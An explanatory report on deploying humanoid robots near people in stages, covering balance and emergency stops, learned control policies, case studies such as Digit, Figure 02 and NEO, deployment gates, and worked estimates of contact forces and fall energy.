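# Deploying humanoid robots around people in stages, and teaching them safe behaviour from experience

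## Why humanoids are hard to make safe near people, and what deploying them in stages means

A humanoid robot has a roughly human layout, with a head, two arms and usually two legs, so it can use the doors, shelves and tools that people already have. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, counted more than 160 models from over 120 companies, with an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. Makers want these machines to work among people, first on open factory floors and eventually in homes. Staged deployment is one proposal for getting there. It expands where a robot may work, which people it may work around, what tasks it may do and how autonomously it may act, in steps based on evidence. The reasons for this caution are how humanoids stay upright and how software controls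 them.

### Balance that depends on power

A chair stays up without help as long as its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its four feet, which engineers call the support polygon. This is static stability. Factory arms bolted to the floor and most wheeled robots also have it, so they stay where they are when switched off. A two-legged robot has a support polygon barely larger than its feet, and in the middle of a step the polygon shrinks to one sole while the body's weight moves past the edge. Only the next footstep and constant small corrections at the ankles, knees and hips prevent a fall. Balance that lasts only while the motors and controller keep correcting it is called dynamic stability.

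The corrections have to be fast. In the simplest model, the robot is a point mass on a stiff rod, at height h above the floor. Any lean grows exponentially at a rate of √(g/h), where g is the acceleration of gravity. For h = 0.9 m, a plausible value for a robot of average height, the rate is 3.3 per second, and a one-degree lean grows to about fourteen degrees within a second. Unlike the rod, a real robot without power may also fold at the knees.

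Industry developed its usual emergency stop on machines that cannot fall over. When someone presses the red button or breaks a light beam at the edge of the danger zone, a circuit cuts the power at once. Safety engineers call this a Category 0 stop, and for a bolted arm it normally ends the danger. A walking humanoid needs power to stay upright, so the same stop makes it fall. Nathan Bivans, whose company FORT Robotics sells robot safety controls, argued in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Prather and Keller describe how a machine of 60 kg or more could tumble or slump onto whatever is beneath it, which in a home could be a toddler or a pet.

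Agility Robotics, the Oregon maker of a warehouse humanoid named Digit, has therefore given it a Category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) explained that the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and lose it only afterwards. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* added that the power stays on until the two-legged robot can stop without falling over.

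That helps only while the motors and the controller still work. A dead battery or a snapped cable has the same effect as an unplanned Category 0 stop. The founder of Neura Robotics, a German company, said in a mid-2026 report carried by Mint that its 80 kg humanoid is designed to try to regain its balance after a joint failure and, if that fails, to collapse onto itself like a demolished building. The description came without test results. Other makers avoid the problem by giving up legs. Dexmate, in California, mounts long arms on a wheeled base with the battery low down, which keeps the robot upright but leaves it without the legs it would need for stairs.

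Balance is also why two established ways of protecting people work poorly for humanoids. Collaborative factory arms limit their force so that a bump is unlikely to injure anyone, but a humanoid can fall onto a person it never touched while working. Wheeled warehouse robots keep their distance and stop when somebody comes close. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, objected in a talk covered by Tech Briefs (2025) that the whole value of a humanoid lies in touching things, so a rule of never making contact would leave it with no useful work. Most existing robot standards assume a fixed or statically stable machine, and *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that standards lag behind the technology.

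### Why learned behaviour comes without a guarantee

A policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements. Many times a second, it takes in camera images, joint angles and forces, and sends commands to the motors. Developers tune the very large number of values in a neural network until the resulting movements get the job done, rather than writing its rules by hand. They do this with recordings of people doing the task or by trial and error in simulation. Balance can be learned this way too. Agility used simulation tools from its supplier to develop a learned model for Digit's whole-body control, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*.

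Learned policies are attractive because they are flexible. A conventional program moves an arm through the same points every time, which suits a car door that always hangs in the same place but not a crumpled towel. The robot trade calls conventional machines deterministic and learned ones probabilistic. These terms are loose, because many trained networks give exactly the same output whenever they receive exactly the same input. But two camera images of a warehouse are almost never identical, and no developer can try every possible image beforehand. A developer can count how often a policy succeeded in tests and estimate how often it will succeed in similar conditions, but that evidence cannot support a promise that the arm will never swing towards somebody's face.

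A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day, as *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out. Actual success rates on hard tasks are far lower. Figure, a Californian robot maker, reported in September 2026 that its policy completed 56% of household chore trials in 30 homes where it had not been trained. It said a version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the Market Business News article that relayed these figures, judged the 56% rate too low for everyday chores. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed robot performance in 2026, warned that a robot's performance may prove brittle in use even when a task looks solved in a demonstration.

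Most of the 44% were presumably harmless failures, such as a badly made bed. The safety concern is the much smaller and mostly unmeasured share of failures that could hurt someone, which needs to be taken seriously in a heavy machine. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that AI can hallucinate and that the company cannot let a humanoid "this big and heavy" act on a wrong answer.

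So makers add safety functions, parts of the control system whose only job is to prevent harm, and run them separately from the policy. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes a separate controller on Agility's newest model, Digit 5, that makes the robot stop or sit down if someone comes too close. Bivans accepts this separation but thinks current safety layers are too crude, because they assume the worst case and halt the robot when slowing down or rerouting would be enough. He has a product to sell here, but his complaint is reasonable for humanoids, because an abrupt halt is itself a hazard.

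### Workcell, cooperative safety, collaborative operation

How much this endangers people depends on the arrangement the robot works in. Three arrangements matter, and the same robot could in principle work in any of them.

A workcell is a fenced or otherwise guarded area that people do not enter while the robot moves. For example, a humanoid might lift plastic bins from a cart to a conveyor behind waist-high panels. If it falls, it hits the floor or the bins, not a person. But workcells take up space and make the robot less useful. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, complained in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse and surround each with Plexiglas walls.

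In cooperative safety, the robot and people share a space at a distance, without touching each other or the same object. In Johnson's example, she walks down a warehouse aisle as a humanoid comes the other way. The robot's sensors must first distinguish her from a stone pillar, and the robot must then respond without endangering her. There is no panel between them to protect her if the sensors fail to detect her.

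Collaborative operation begins when the robot and a person work on the same object or may touch each other. When a humanoid hands someone a cup of coffee, both hold the cup for a moment, so the robot cannot keep its distance. Helping an elderly person out of bed involves more physical contact. Prather and Keller consider this task outside the scope of the current standard for collaborative robots.

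Not everyone uses these terms in the same way. Kevin Reese, the Agility safety engineer who leads work on an international standard for these robots, described the stages as workcell, collaborative operation and then close interaction. They follow the same order as the account above, from separation towards contact. He was speaking in Seoul in February 2026, and ZDNet Korea reported the talk in *애질리티로보틱스 "휴머노이드, 집보다 공장이 먼저"*.

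### The loop, and the reason for it

Staged deployment can look like a ladder with three rungs. It is better to think of it as a loop that a company runs many times, often within a single rung:

1. The company fixes the operating conditions, meaning the places, people, speeds, loads and tasks within which the robot may work. An example would be empty bins, from one cart to one conveyor, behind panels, with trained staff outside.
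2. It operates the robot and records what happens. The record should include falls, dropped loads, interventions (moments when a human supervisor takes over or stops the robot) and near misses, events that could have hurt someone but did not.
3. It improves the robot. Engineers trace each event to a cause, then repair a part, change the layout or retrain the policy. Some of the lessons concern the work itself: Digit acquired a skill for setting surplus goods aside after a customer's workflow turned out less regular than expected.
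4. It decides, on the evidence, whether to widen the conditions. The answer may be no, and a bad enough record should narrow them.

Deploying robots in stages limits expected harm while their safety is still uncertain. Expected harm is roughly N × p × s, where N is the number of encounters between robots and people, p is the chance that an encounter goes wrong, and s is the severity of the injury when it does. Before a robot has worked anywhere, nobody knows p well. A first stage keeps N low by limiting access and s low by limiting speed and load, while the record of encounters narrows the estimate of p. A design mistake then does less harm than it would after ten thousand deliveries. Reese argues for starting in industry on similar grounds, because a factory can control who enters and train its workers, whereas a home may contain a baby.

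Aviation offers a precedent for deployment in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares the thousand or so flights that might precede certification with the more than 62 million that the Airbus A320 series had already made. So few test flights cannot support a forecast for the lifetime of an aircraft type, but they may support one for the first six months of a small fleet. Six months without failure then support a forecast for the next six months of a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach for self-driving vehicles, called "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage to a cautious estimate of the chance that the next limited period of operation will be free of failures.

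The analogy is weak in one respect, however. An airliner makes much the same sort of flight in its seventh month as in its first, whereas a humanoid that leaves its workcell meets people, who hardly appear in its record. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours at customer sites by September 2026, but the earlier Digits had to stay behind barriers. Those hours are good evidence about falls, worn joints and dropped bins, but not about what happens when a worker steps round a corner into the robot's path. The barrier makes this stage safe by keeping N close to zero, so the stage provides almost no evidence about p.

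Self-driving cars suffer less from this. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends deploying at pilot scale and correcting the causes of near misses, which are usually much more common than crashes and so build confidence faster than losses accumulate. But a test car shares the street with other people from its first day on public roads, whereas a humanoid in an empty workcell has no near misses with people. Makers interviewed in mid-2026 knew of no humanoid that had seriously hurt or killed anyone, but this record has the same weakness. So few humanoids have been near people that it is compatible with a wide range of values for p.

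Engineers can gather some of the missing evidence without putting anyone at risk, by checking whether the robot's sensors detect workers walking past outside the panels and by pushing dummies into its path. It is harder to test in advance how people will behave once they lose interest in the robot. A company also can't rely on simply running the robot for more hours in the old setting. In a worked example for autonomous vehicles in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), failure-free scenarios under the old conditions raised confidence about the new ones only up to a limit.

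1X, an American firm with Norwegian roots, has chosen a different starting place and sells its humanoid NEO straight into homes, where the training data are richer because every household keeps different things in different places. It stages deployment by restricting the robot's tasks and autonomy instead of where it works. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reported that cooking is blocked at first and that an employee in a virtual-reality headset guides the robot remotely, by appointment, through chores it has not yet mastered, which is called teleoperation. NEO's low weight is a real argument for this approach, since it weighs 30 kg and has a soft body, while Digit 5 weighs 129 kg. Teleoperation is a weaker argument where falls are concerned, because NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial with a human operator in control.

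### Where the field stands in late 2026

Most humanoids in industry still work behind barriers, including Agility's robots at nine customer facilities. In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which is designed to share floors with people. The company expects early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year, so the robot's safety around people is still an announced design with no public record of operation. Home robots still rely on human operators. 1X advertises NEO at $20,000, with first US deliveries in 2026 and remote experts for harder chores. Fortune (2025) noted that NEO did nothing autonomously in a test run for a reporter. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics has opened a pilot of robot cleaning at $30 an hour to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. The international standard for robots that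 must balance actively is due by mid-2028, some months after Digit 5 is supposed to be on general sale.

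## The stages used so far, and what changes from one to the next

Workcell, cooperative safety and collaborative operation describe how close people may come to a robot. From one stage to the next, a developer can also relax limits on at least five things: the place, the people in it, the robot's speed and load, its task, and its independence from human supervision.

### Five things that can widen

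The location determines physical conditions such as whether the floor is level, where the stairs are and how often somebody moves the furniture. Most of these stay constant in a factory, so a developer can rehearse the work beforehand, which no company could do for ten thousand kitchens. According to *Agility’s Humanoid Deployment Process*, Agility Robotics prepares for a pilot by rebuilding the customer's workflow in simulation and on its own premises, including the buttons its robot Digit will have to push.

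The people around the robot differ from one stage to the next in number, in what they know, and in what they can do. A trained warehouse worker knows where the robot walks and can step aside. A visitor may not know this, and a crawling baby can't step aside. The people can also change while the place stays the same. A flat where two adults live becomes a different setting when their grandchildren visit, and the robot's maker can't control that.

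Speed and load mostly affect how bad an accident would be. A developer can cap both in software, but the caps don't reduce the robot's own weight. The task determines what the robot holds and where its hands go. Carrying a pan of hot oil is more dangerous than carrying an empty plastic bin, even in the same room, around the same people and at the same walking speed.

A robot's independence from supervision depends on who notices and corrects its mistakes. At the lowest level, a person steers every movement by teleoperation. At higher levels, a person watches and can intervene, or is only on call. At the highest level, the robot works a whole shift with nobody watching. Closer supervision usually means fewer mistakes, but it makes the robot rely on a connection and on somebody's attention. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera after its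 remote operator apparently disconnected.

Developers change these five separately. AIR, a wheeled humanoid from a Swiss company, is meant to stand beside factory staff from the start, without a cage (Embodied AI, 2026). A human operator controls it at the beginning of every job, and its software learns from recordings of those runs until it can do the task by itself. The company says this typically takes a month, after which the operator stays available for surprises. AIR therefore starts with wide access to people and no independence. Digit, in contrast, has carried bins without a person steering it, but behind panels.

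The stages therefore cannot all be ranked in a single order. One stage clearly comes after another only if it is at least as wide in all five respects and wider in at least one. Digit behind panels in three warehouses comes after Digit behind panels in one. NEO in a living room and Digit 5 on a factory floor cannot be ordered this way, because NEO meets children and rugs, while Digit 5 weighs more than four times as much. Much of the disagreement about which places should come first is about how to compare stages like these.

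The five also interact. A 20 kg crate poses little danger to people outside a workcell but a great deal to someone standing next to the robot. A company that raises the load and removes the barrier in the same month therefore adds more risk than the two changes would add separately. If something then goes wrong, its engineers will also have more trouble telling which change caused it.

The table gives a real robot for each stage that developers have used or announced, starting with the ones that keep people furthest away.

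| Stage | Robot | Place and people | Task and load | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal at the maker's site | Digit, before each customer pilot | Copy of the customer's workflow, Agility staff only | The customer's own goods | Agility engineers |
| Workcell in a working warehouse | Digit 4 at GXO, since 2024 | Barriers keep workers out | Plastic bins, up to about 16 kg | Fleet software and site staff; share of tasks needing a person unpublished |
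| Guarded area in a car plant | Figure 02 at BMW, 2025 | Added barriers and partitions | Sheet-metal parts for welding | Amount of human help unreported |
| Shared floor, operator in control at first | AIR, in customer tests in late 2026 | Beside factory staff, no cage | Manual tasks that need dexterity | Operator steers, later stays on call |
| Shared floor at a distance | Digit 5, early access planned for the first half of 2027 | Factory and warehouse staff, no barriers | Up to 22.7 kg, many more tasks | Autonomous by design |
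| Employees' homes | NEO, 2026 | 1X staff and whoever lives with them | Household chores | Autonomy and remote operators |
| Customers' homes | NEO, first US deliveries planned for 2026 | Families, guests and pets; owner sets no-go areas | Basic chores, no cooking at first | Remote expert by appointment for unfamiliar chores |

### Digit: three years behind barriers

Agility Robotics says in *Built for the Real World* that it began as a small academic research team that ran its experiments far from the public and gave safety a low priority. That changed when it had paying customers, starting with a deployment at Amazon in 2023. Up to its third generation, Agility's Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot's body, but the robot would fall when the connection to the controller failed. The next design put a dedicated safety computer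 on board, which can step in when the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also added the Category 1 stop and a control pendant for the customer's staff.

That is a good public example of a developer learning from one stage before moving to the next. Agility attributes the redesign to experience in the field, though an engineer might have predicted the fault in the external controller from the design alone. This is the company's own account, and it gives no count of how often the robots fell.

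The longest deployment is at GXO, a logistics company that runs warehouses for other firms. GXO piloted Digit in late 2023 and in June 2024 announced a multi-year agreement to use it at a warehouse for the clothing brand Spanx, where the robots take bins from wheeled robots and put them on conveyors (GXO, 2024). By September 2026 Digit had moved more than 100,000 bins at GXO's Georgia site, with about 98% accuracy "while on-task", according to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. Agility does not explain what counts as accurate. If the figure refers to bins handled correctly, then roughly 2,000 bins were mishandled, and the workcell kept people away from any that fell.

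Even these numbers are hard to interpret. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog's reading of Agility's stock-market filing and investor slides, found three robots listed at GXO. Nobody has published the hours per robot, the bins moved per robot per hour or the share of tasks that need a person. Without that share, outsiders can't place Digit on the scale of independence. Agility reports 65,000 hours for the whole fleet, about as many as 32 full-time workers put in over a year. That is substantial for a new kind of machine but tiny compared with the operating hours of the fleets that other industries use to estimate how often rare accidents happen.

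The number of robots at other sites is uncertain too. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, said in December 2025 and again in July 2026 that three Digits worked in its American plants, while Agility's slides give eight. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary had contracted for seven after a pilot and was deploying three of them in the spring of 2026. Claims Journal reported in September that Agility operated in nine customer facilities, but Nexithon Technologies calls these facilities "committed", which may include sites where no robot has started work. Nexithon's warning against counting all nine as proven deployments is fair, but it goes too far in calling GXO the only deployment a customer has confirmed, since Schaeffler has confirmed three robots.

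Agility Robotics deploys Digit in three stages for each customer. It first shows at its own site that Digit can do the task, then runs a pilot in a cordoned-off area at the customer's site, and finally moves Digit onto the production line. By the end, the customer has 90 days of operating data. The setting and the work become more realistic at each stage, but people's access never widens, because Agility keeps Digit 4 in a workcell during both the pilot and regular service.

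Digit 5 is supposed to work without the barrier by detecting people and reacting to them in time. Its maximum load also rises from about 16 kg to 22.7 kg, and its reach from 1.7 m to 2.2 m. The work expands from moving bins to unloading pallets, feeding machines, assembling kits and inspecting goods, for more than 20 hours a day. Agility says it built the robot to requirements that customers gave it after three years with Digit 4. This makes sense as product development but less sense as staging, because a new body, a heavier load, new tasks and the loss of the barrier would all come at once.

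At GXO, Agility seems likely to change the site and the robot at different times. Digit is to start work at two more GXO warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, in early 2027. Agility Robotics (2026) plans to begin there with Digit 4 and switch to Digit 5 as it becomes available. Each new site would therefore start with a familiar robot in its workcell, and the new robot would arrive once staff and engineers know the building. Early access is also a separate stage before general sale.

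### Figure 02 at BMW

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used Figure 02, an earlier humanoid from the Californian maker Figure, in a ten-month pilot in 2025. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding, and it had to keep pace with the welding station. According to BMW figures reported by Market Business News, it handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and helped build over 30,000 X3 cars. That is an average of about one part every 50 seconds and 29 hours of operation a week, a long run at a real production task for a humanoid.

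The pilot expanded the robot's task from demonstrations to regular production, but did not give people more access to the area where it worked. BMW's account describes extra safety barriers and partitions, as well as better 5G coverage in the hall. So although the plant was full of workers, nobody was near the robot while it moved. Descriptions such as "working in a car factory" make the pilot sound closer to cooperative safety than it was.

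The figures come from the customer, BMW, which makes them somewhat better evidence than a maker's claim, although BMW was a partner in the pilot and had its own reasons to present it well. The Market Business News report gives only output figures and omits falls, dropped parts and interventions, so a reader can calculate how fast Figure 02 worked but not how often a person had to step in. Figure's later household trials show that the company is interested in homes as well as factories, but they measured whether the robot finished the chore, not whether it was safe around a family.

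### NEO and Sprout: starting small, close to people

1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025 and started full-scale production in California the following April. The first robots went to its research laboratory and to what it calls internal home testing, not to customers (1X, 2026). Smartmania reported that employees had priority for robots from the first weeks of production and tried them in their own homes. So even a company that goes straight to homes has a stage before the public one. An employee knows what the robot can't do and can report problems to the people who will fix them. The employee's partner and children haven't had that training, so this stage is less controlled than it looks.

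For paying customers, 1X limits which tasks NEO does and how independently it does them. NEO is meant to do basic chores by itself from the start and learn others later, partly from sessions in which remote experts guide it. Besides the early block on cooking, owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter. 1X offers this mostly for privacy, typically in bedrooms and bathrooms, but the same setting could keep NEO out of a nursery. Barring NEO from a room also means it can't clean there.

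Owners can also steer NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, using a phone app and a headset, which works against these limits. A factory would probably not let a visitor control its robots, but this feature puts an untrained operator in charge of one in a room they may not be able to see properly, possibly with other people in it.

NEO's low weight is central to the company's case, but the robot can handle heavy loads. According to SlashGear, it can lift 70 kg and carry 25 kg, slightly more than Digit 5 can carry. A full load would almost double its weight. Its tendon-driven joints limit the force it can exert by accident, which helps if it bumps into someone but does much less to protect a person under a falling box. Capping the load in the first year would be a simple precaution. Smartmania lists blocked cooking and no-go areas among the early restrictions, but no load cap.

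How independent NEO will be at first is unclear. When the Wall Street Journal spent a day testing it in October 2025, the robot completed no task without its human operator. Bernt Børnich, the founder and chief executive of 1X, said it would do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first. In the most recent accounts, customers are still waiting for deliveries. Market Business News, writing after 24 September 2026, described US deliveries that year as a company plan, and Smartmania expected some American buyers to receive their robots before the end of the year. The 10,000 robots that 1X said had sold out in five days were only reserved, with a refundable $200 deposit, so they cannot provide a safety record from customers' homes.

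Fauna Robotics, a New York company, builds the first restriction into the robot's body. Its humanoid, Sprout, is light and roughly as tall as a young child, and Fauna has aimed it at developers before families. Nobody can undo this restriction by accident, as they could by raising a heavy robot's speed limit in a software update. But a robot of Sprout's size can't reach a high shelf or lift a full crate, so a company that starts this way may eventually need a larger robot, and will then have to collect much of its evidence again.

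### Factory first or home first

Agility thinks the home should come last. Its co-founder Jonathan Hurst said in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*, an article produced by the computing company Nebius, that household humanoids were more than ten years away and would arrive "after all of these industries". He cited the children, pets, narrow hallways and wet floors found in homes. Between the factory and the home, Agility expects robots to work first in the back rooms of hospitals and shops, among trained employees, and then at counters and in shops where they meet the public.

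The best argument for this order is that the developer's mistakes come to light where they are less likely to hurt anyone. Agility Robotics discovered a fault in its safety controller that made its robot fall, but the robot was behind barriers at the time. The same fault in a nursery might have killed someone. Agility's *The Realistic Pathway to Home* says that falls are acceptable in a workcell while engineers work out the problems, but unacceptable in a home. In a factory, the developer can also make assumptions about floors and people and then check them. Companies already pay for dull work such as moving bins, so the developer can earn money and lower its costs without rushing. In testimony to the US Senate, Agility called this path both the fastest and the most responsible.

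1X answers that robots learn the wrong things in a factory. A robot that has carried the same bin a million times has learned little about laundry, and no number of hours in a place without toddlers will show how it behaves around one. Børnich describes the arrangement with early buyers as a kind of social contract, in which they supply data from their homes because the robot can't improve without it. They can refuse, and 1X promises that the robot will still work. 1X would say that if a robot has to go into homes first, it should be a soft one that weighs 30 kg and has a short list of chores.

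Agility partly concedes this. It accepts that homes will require a lot of data specific to each action, and it expects to offer lighter, smaller and more dexterous robots for them. But it seems to underestimate how much changing the robot matters. If the robot that enters homes is not Digit, much of what Digit's hours of operation have shown about falls, joints and stopping will not apply to it. Agility's methods will still be valuable, including its hazard assessments, separate safety computer and experienced team's habits, but they cannot show how safely the new robot operates in practice.

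The 1X argument is mainly about skill, which is its weakness. A home may be the best place to learn how to fold towels, but that doesn't make it an acceptable place to discover a fault in the balance controller. The variety also doesn't all have to come from robots in customers' homes. In Figure's household trials, a comparison that kept the other training conditions the same found that most of the robot's success depended on the dataset of human behaviour. The result comes from Figure itself, but if it is even roughly right, a company can get a good part of what it needs from recordings of people.

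It is fairer to compare the stages by which people are near which robot than by the names of the places. In a workcell, a heavy robot operates with almost no people nearby. Digit 5 is heavier and would work near adults who know it is there, in buildings where the employer decides who comes in. NEO is light, but it would be near anybody who happens to be in the house, including people who are asleep and children too young to walk. Putting NEO in homes could still be a careful stage if it were limited to 20 adult volunteers, a low speed and a small load, and it would arguably be more informative than another year behind panels.

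The case for starting in homes supports a small pilot much better than it supports selling to everyone who left a deposit, because a large fleet accumulates hours quickly. 1X says its factory can build 10,000 robots a year. If 10,000 NEOs each moved around a home for two hours a day, they would log more hours in four days than the 65,000 that Digit collected in nearly three years. A design fault that appears once in 65,000 hours would then appear in homes about twice a week. For a robot of Digit's weight, starting in factories seems right, because restricting its chores would not make a 129 kg fall harmless to a child.

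Both companies have a commercial interest in their positions. Agility sells to warehouses and 1X sells to households, and each recommends the order in which its own product comes first. Other robots, such as Kachaka, fit neither position. Kachaka is a small wheeled robot from Japan that delivers mail among office workers in Tokyo. It can't fall over and carries small packages, so it had little reason to spend years in a workcell. Its maker uses learned software to recognise obstacles but not to decide how the robot moves.

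Many humanoids have skipped the sequence. According to Nexithon Technologies, Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025, that only a few thousand were doing work, and that most of the rest were for entertainment. Shows and exhibitions put robots near crowds who have had no training and may include children. Agility Robotics argues that when a robot bumps into or strikes somebody at such a demonstration, it can only mean that its maker did not put safety first. This is a harsh judgement from a competitor, but neither a factory-first nor a home-first plan would have started with public shows.

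### What has to happen before the next step

A gate is a condition, set in advance, that a robot must meet before its developer widens the operating conditions. A useful gate needs a measure, a threshold and someone to judge the result. Of these developers, Agility has published the most about its conditions, but it has not published a number for injuries or near misses.

The 90-day programme for new customers measures uptime, throughput, reliability and the effect on the customer's operation. These measures help a warehouse manager decide whether to rent more robots, but none of them concerns harm to people, so a robot could do well on all of them and still be unfit to work without a barrier. In its announcement of Digit 5, Agility Robotics gives launch dates and lists safety features, but names no safety result that the robot must reach first. For the home, the company asks for a statistical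 estimate of the risk of injury, validated by third parties, together with formal hazard assessments and international standards. This is the right kind of condition, but it doesn't specify how low the risk must be.

The other companies have made less public. For NEO, the accounts in Smartmania and Market Business News give dates, restrictions and promises of growing autonomy, but no result the robot must achieve before 1X unblocks cooking or ships to more homes. The report on Figure 02 likewise gives no condition for removing BMW's barriers. It is unclear whether Fauna has set one for Sprout. Embodied AI hands control from the operator to AIR once the robot can do the task itself. The company mentions one threshold, an electronics manufacturer's request for 90% reliability in handling cables, which its two-armed factory cell exceeded by reaching 98%. However, the customer set that target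 for the work, and it doesn't measure safety, since putting a cable in the wrong place injures nobody.

Commercial contracts also contain conditions, and these may have more force than anything on a company's website. According to Nexithon Technologies' blog, which describes a filing on the deal, Agility has orders worth more than $300 million for 1,000 Digit 5 robots from a single customer, which is a related party. Agility had built about ten Digit 5 robots by then. The order depends on milestones, features and specifications, and it includes warrants (rights to buy shares) that take effect as the robots go into service. Both companies would gain from a quick rollout, so it matters whether any of the milestones concerns injuries to people, but the blog does not list them.

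## How much harm a contact or a fall can do

A safety gate needs a measure of harm. Engineers have had one for a robot arm bumping into an adult since 2016, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. It limits the force on each part of the body, and engineers can use those limits to calculate how fast the robot may move. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces where the limits come from and notes that ISO copied them unchanged into its 2025 standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2.

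### The speed limit for a collaborative arm

The limits are based largely on the point at which pressure begins to hurt. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured this by pressing on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Pain normally starts before injury does, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. But the volunteers included no children or frail people, which matters far more in a home than in a factory. The tests also used slow pressing. People tolerate more force when it is brief, so the specification allows at least twice as much for contacts shorter than half a second.

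To get from force to speed, the specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, m_R, stands for the part of the robot that takes part in the collision, and the other, m_H, for the part of the body it hits. The spring is the person's tissue, with stiffness k. As it compresses, the robot slows down and the body part starts to move. The force peaks when both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so this shared speed is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H), where v is the robot's speed before contact. The kinetic energy missing at that moment has gone into the tissue:

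E = ½μv² = F²/(2k), with 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

Here F is the permitted force and μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. Solving for v gives the speed limit:

v ≤ F/√(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces a table that gives the chest a permitted force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and a mass of 40 kg. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load therefore counts as 15 kg, which makes the reduced mass μ of the arm and chest about 10.9 kg. The permitted force doubles to 280 N for a brief blow, so the arm may move at up to 280/√(10.9 × 25,000), or 0.54 m/s. At that speed it would push the chest in by 11 mm and transfer 1.6 J, about the energy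 of a small apple dropped from head height.

If the person is standing against a wall, the chest can't move away, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite. Under the 140 N limit for sustained pressure, the same arm may then move at no more than 0.23 m/s.

The arm has to be this slow before it touches anyone. Early designs tried to stop the robot once it sensed a contact, but *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that they react too late to reduce the first spike of force much. The tabulated forces assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, so an arm holding a screwdriver needs a lower limit than one with a bare, rounded hand. Zanella and colleagues add that counting half the moving mass is often too cautious, although in some arm positions it underestimates the danger.

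The same formula gives a rough speed limit for a whole humanoid walking into somebody. An unloaded NEO weighs 30 kg, which counts as 15 kg in the formula, so it has the same limit of 0.54 m/s, well below the 1.4 m/s walking speed that 1X lists. The limit for Digit 5, at 129 kg, is 0.36 m/s. The limit is at least 0.28 m/s for a robot of any weight, because μ cannot exceed the 40 kg of the chest. So in this model a bump from Digit 5 is only moderately worse than one from NEO, although Digit 5 is much heavier.

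### What a fall releases

When a robot falls, its whole weight contributes to the impact, and gravity sets its speed. The model above instead covers a robot that stays upright and moves at a chosen speed, which an engineer can lower to make the robot safer.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception*, a 2026 paper on accidents between people and humanoids, sorts 126 recorded events into twelve kinds. Falls onto a person are the most common, with 18 events, compared with 15 blows from an arm or torso and 12 cases of crushing or pinching during a handover. These counts aren't accident rates, because they depend on how the events were collected, but a limit on contact force alone would miss falls, the largest group.

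A fall releases energy equal to mass × g × drop, where g is 9.81 m/s² and the drop is how far the robot's centre of mass descends. The table compares NEO and Digit 5 with two other humanoids. Sprout weighs 22.7 kg and is 1.07 m tall, according to *Fauna Sprout* (2026). Atlas, an industrial model, weighs 90 kg and is 1.9 m tall, according to its maker, Boston Dynamics (2026). All the drops are assumptions. A standing robot's drop is about half its height, and Digit 5 is given the same drop as NEO, which is 1.68 m tall. A seated robot sits on the floor with its trunk upright and then topples.

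| Robot | Mass | Assumed drop, standing | Energy, standing | Assumed drop, seated | Energy, seated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprout | 22.7 kg | 0.55 m | 120 J | 0.2 m | 45 J |
| NEO | 30 kg | 0.85 m | 250 J | 0.3 m | 90 J |
| Atlas | 90 kg | 0.95 m | 840 J | 0.35 m | 310 J |
| Digit 5 | 129 kg | 0.85 m | 1,100 J | 0.3 m | 380 J |

Sitting down removes about two thirds of the energy a robot would release in a fall, which is the physical reason for having it sit when someone approaches. But a seated Digit 5 that tips over still releases more energy than a NEO that falls from standing.

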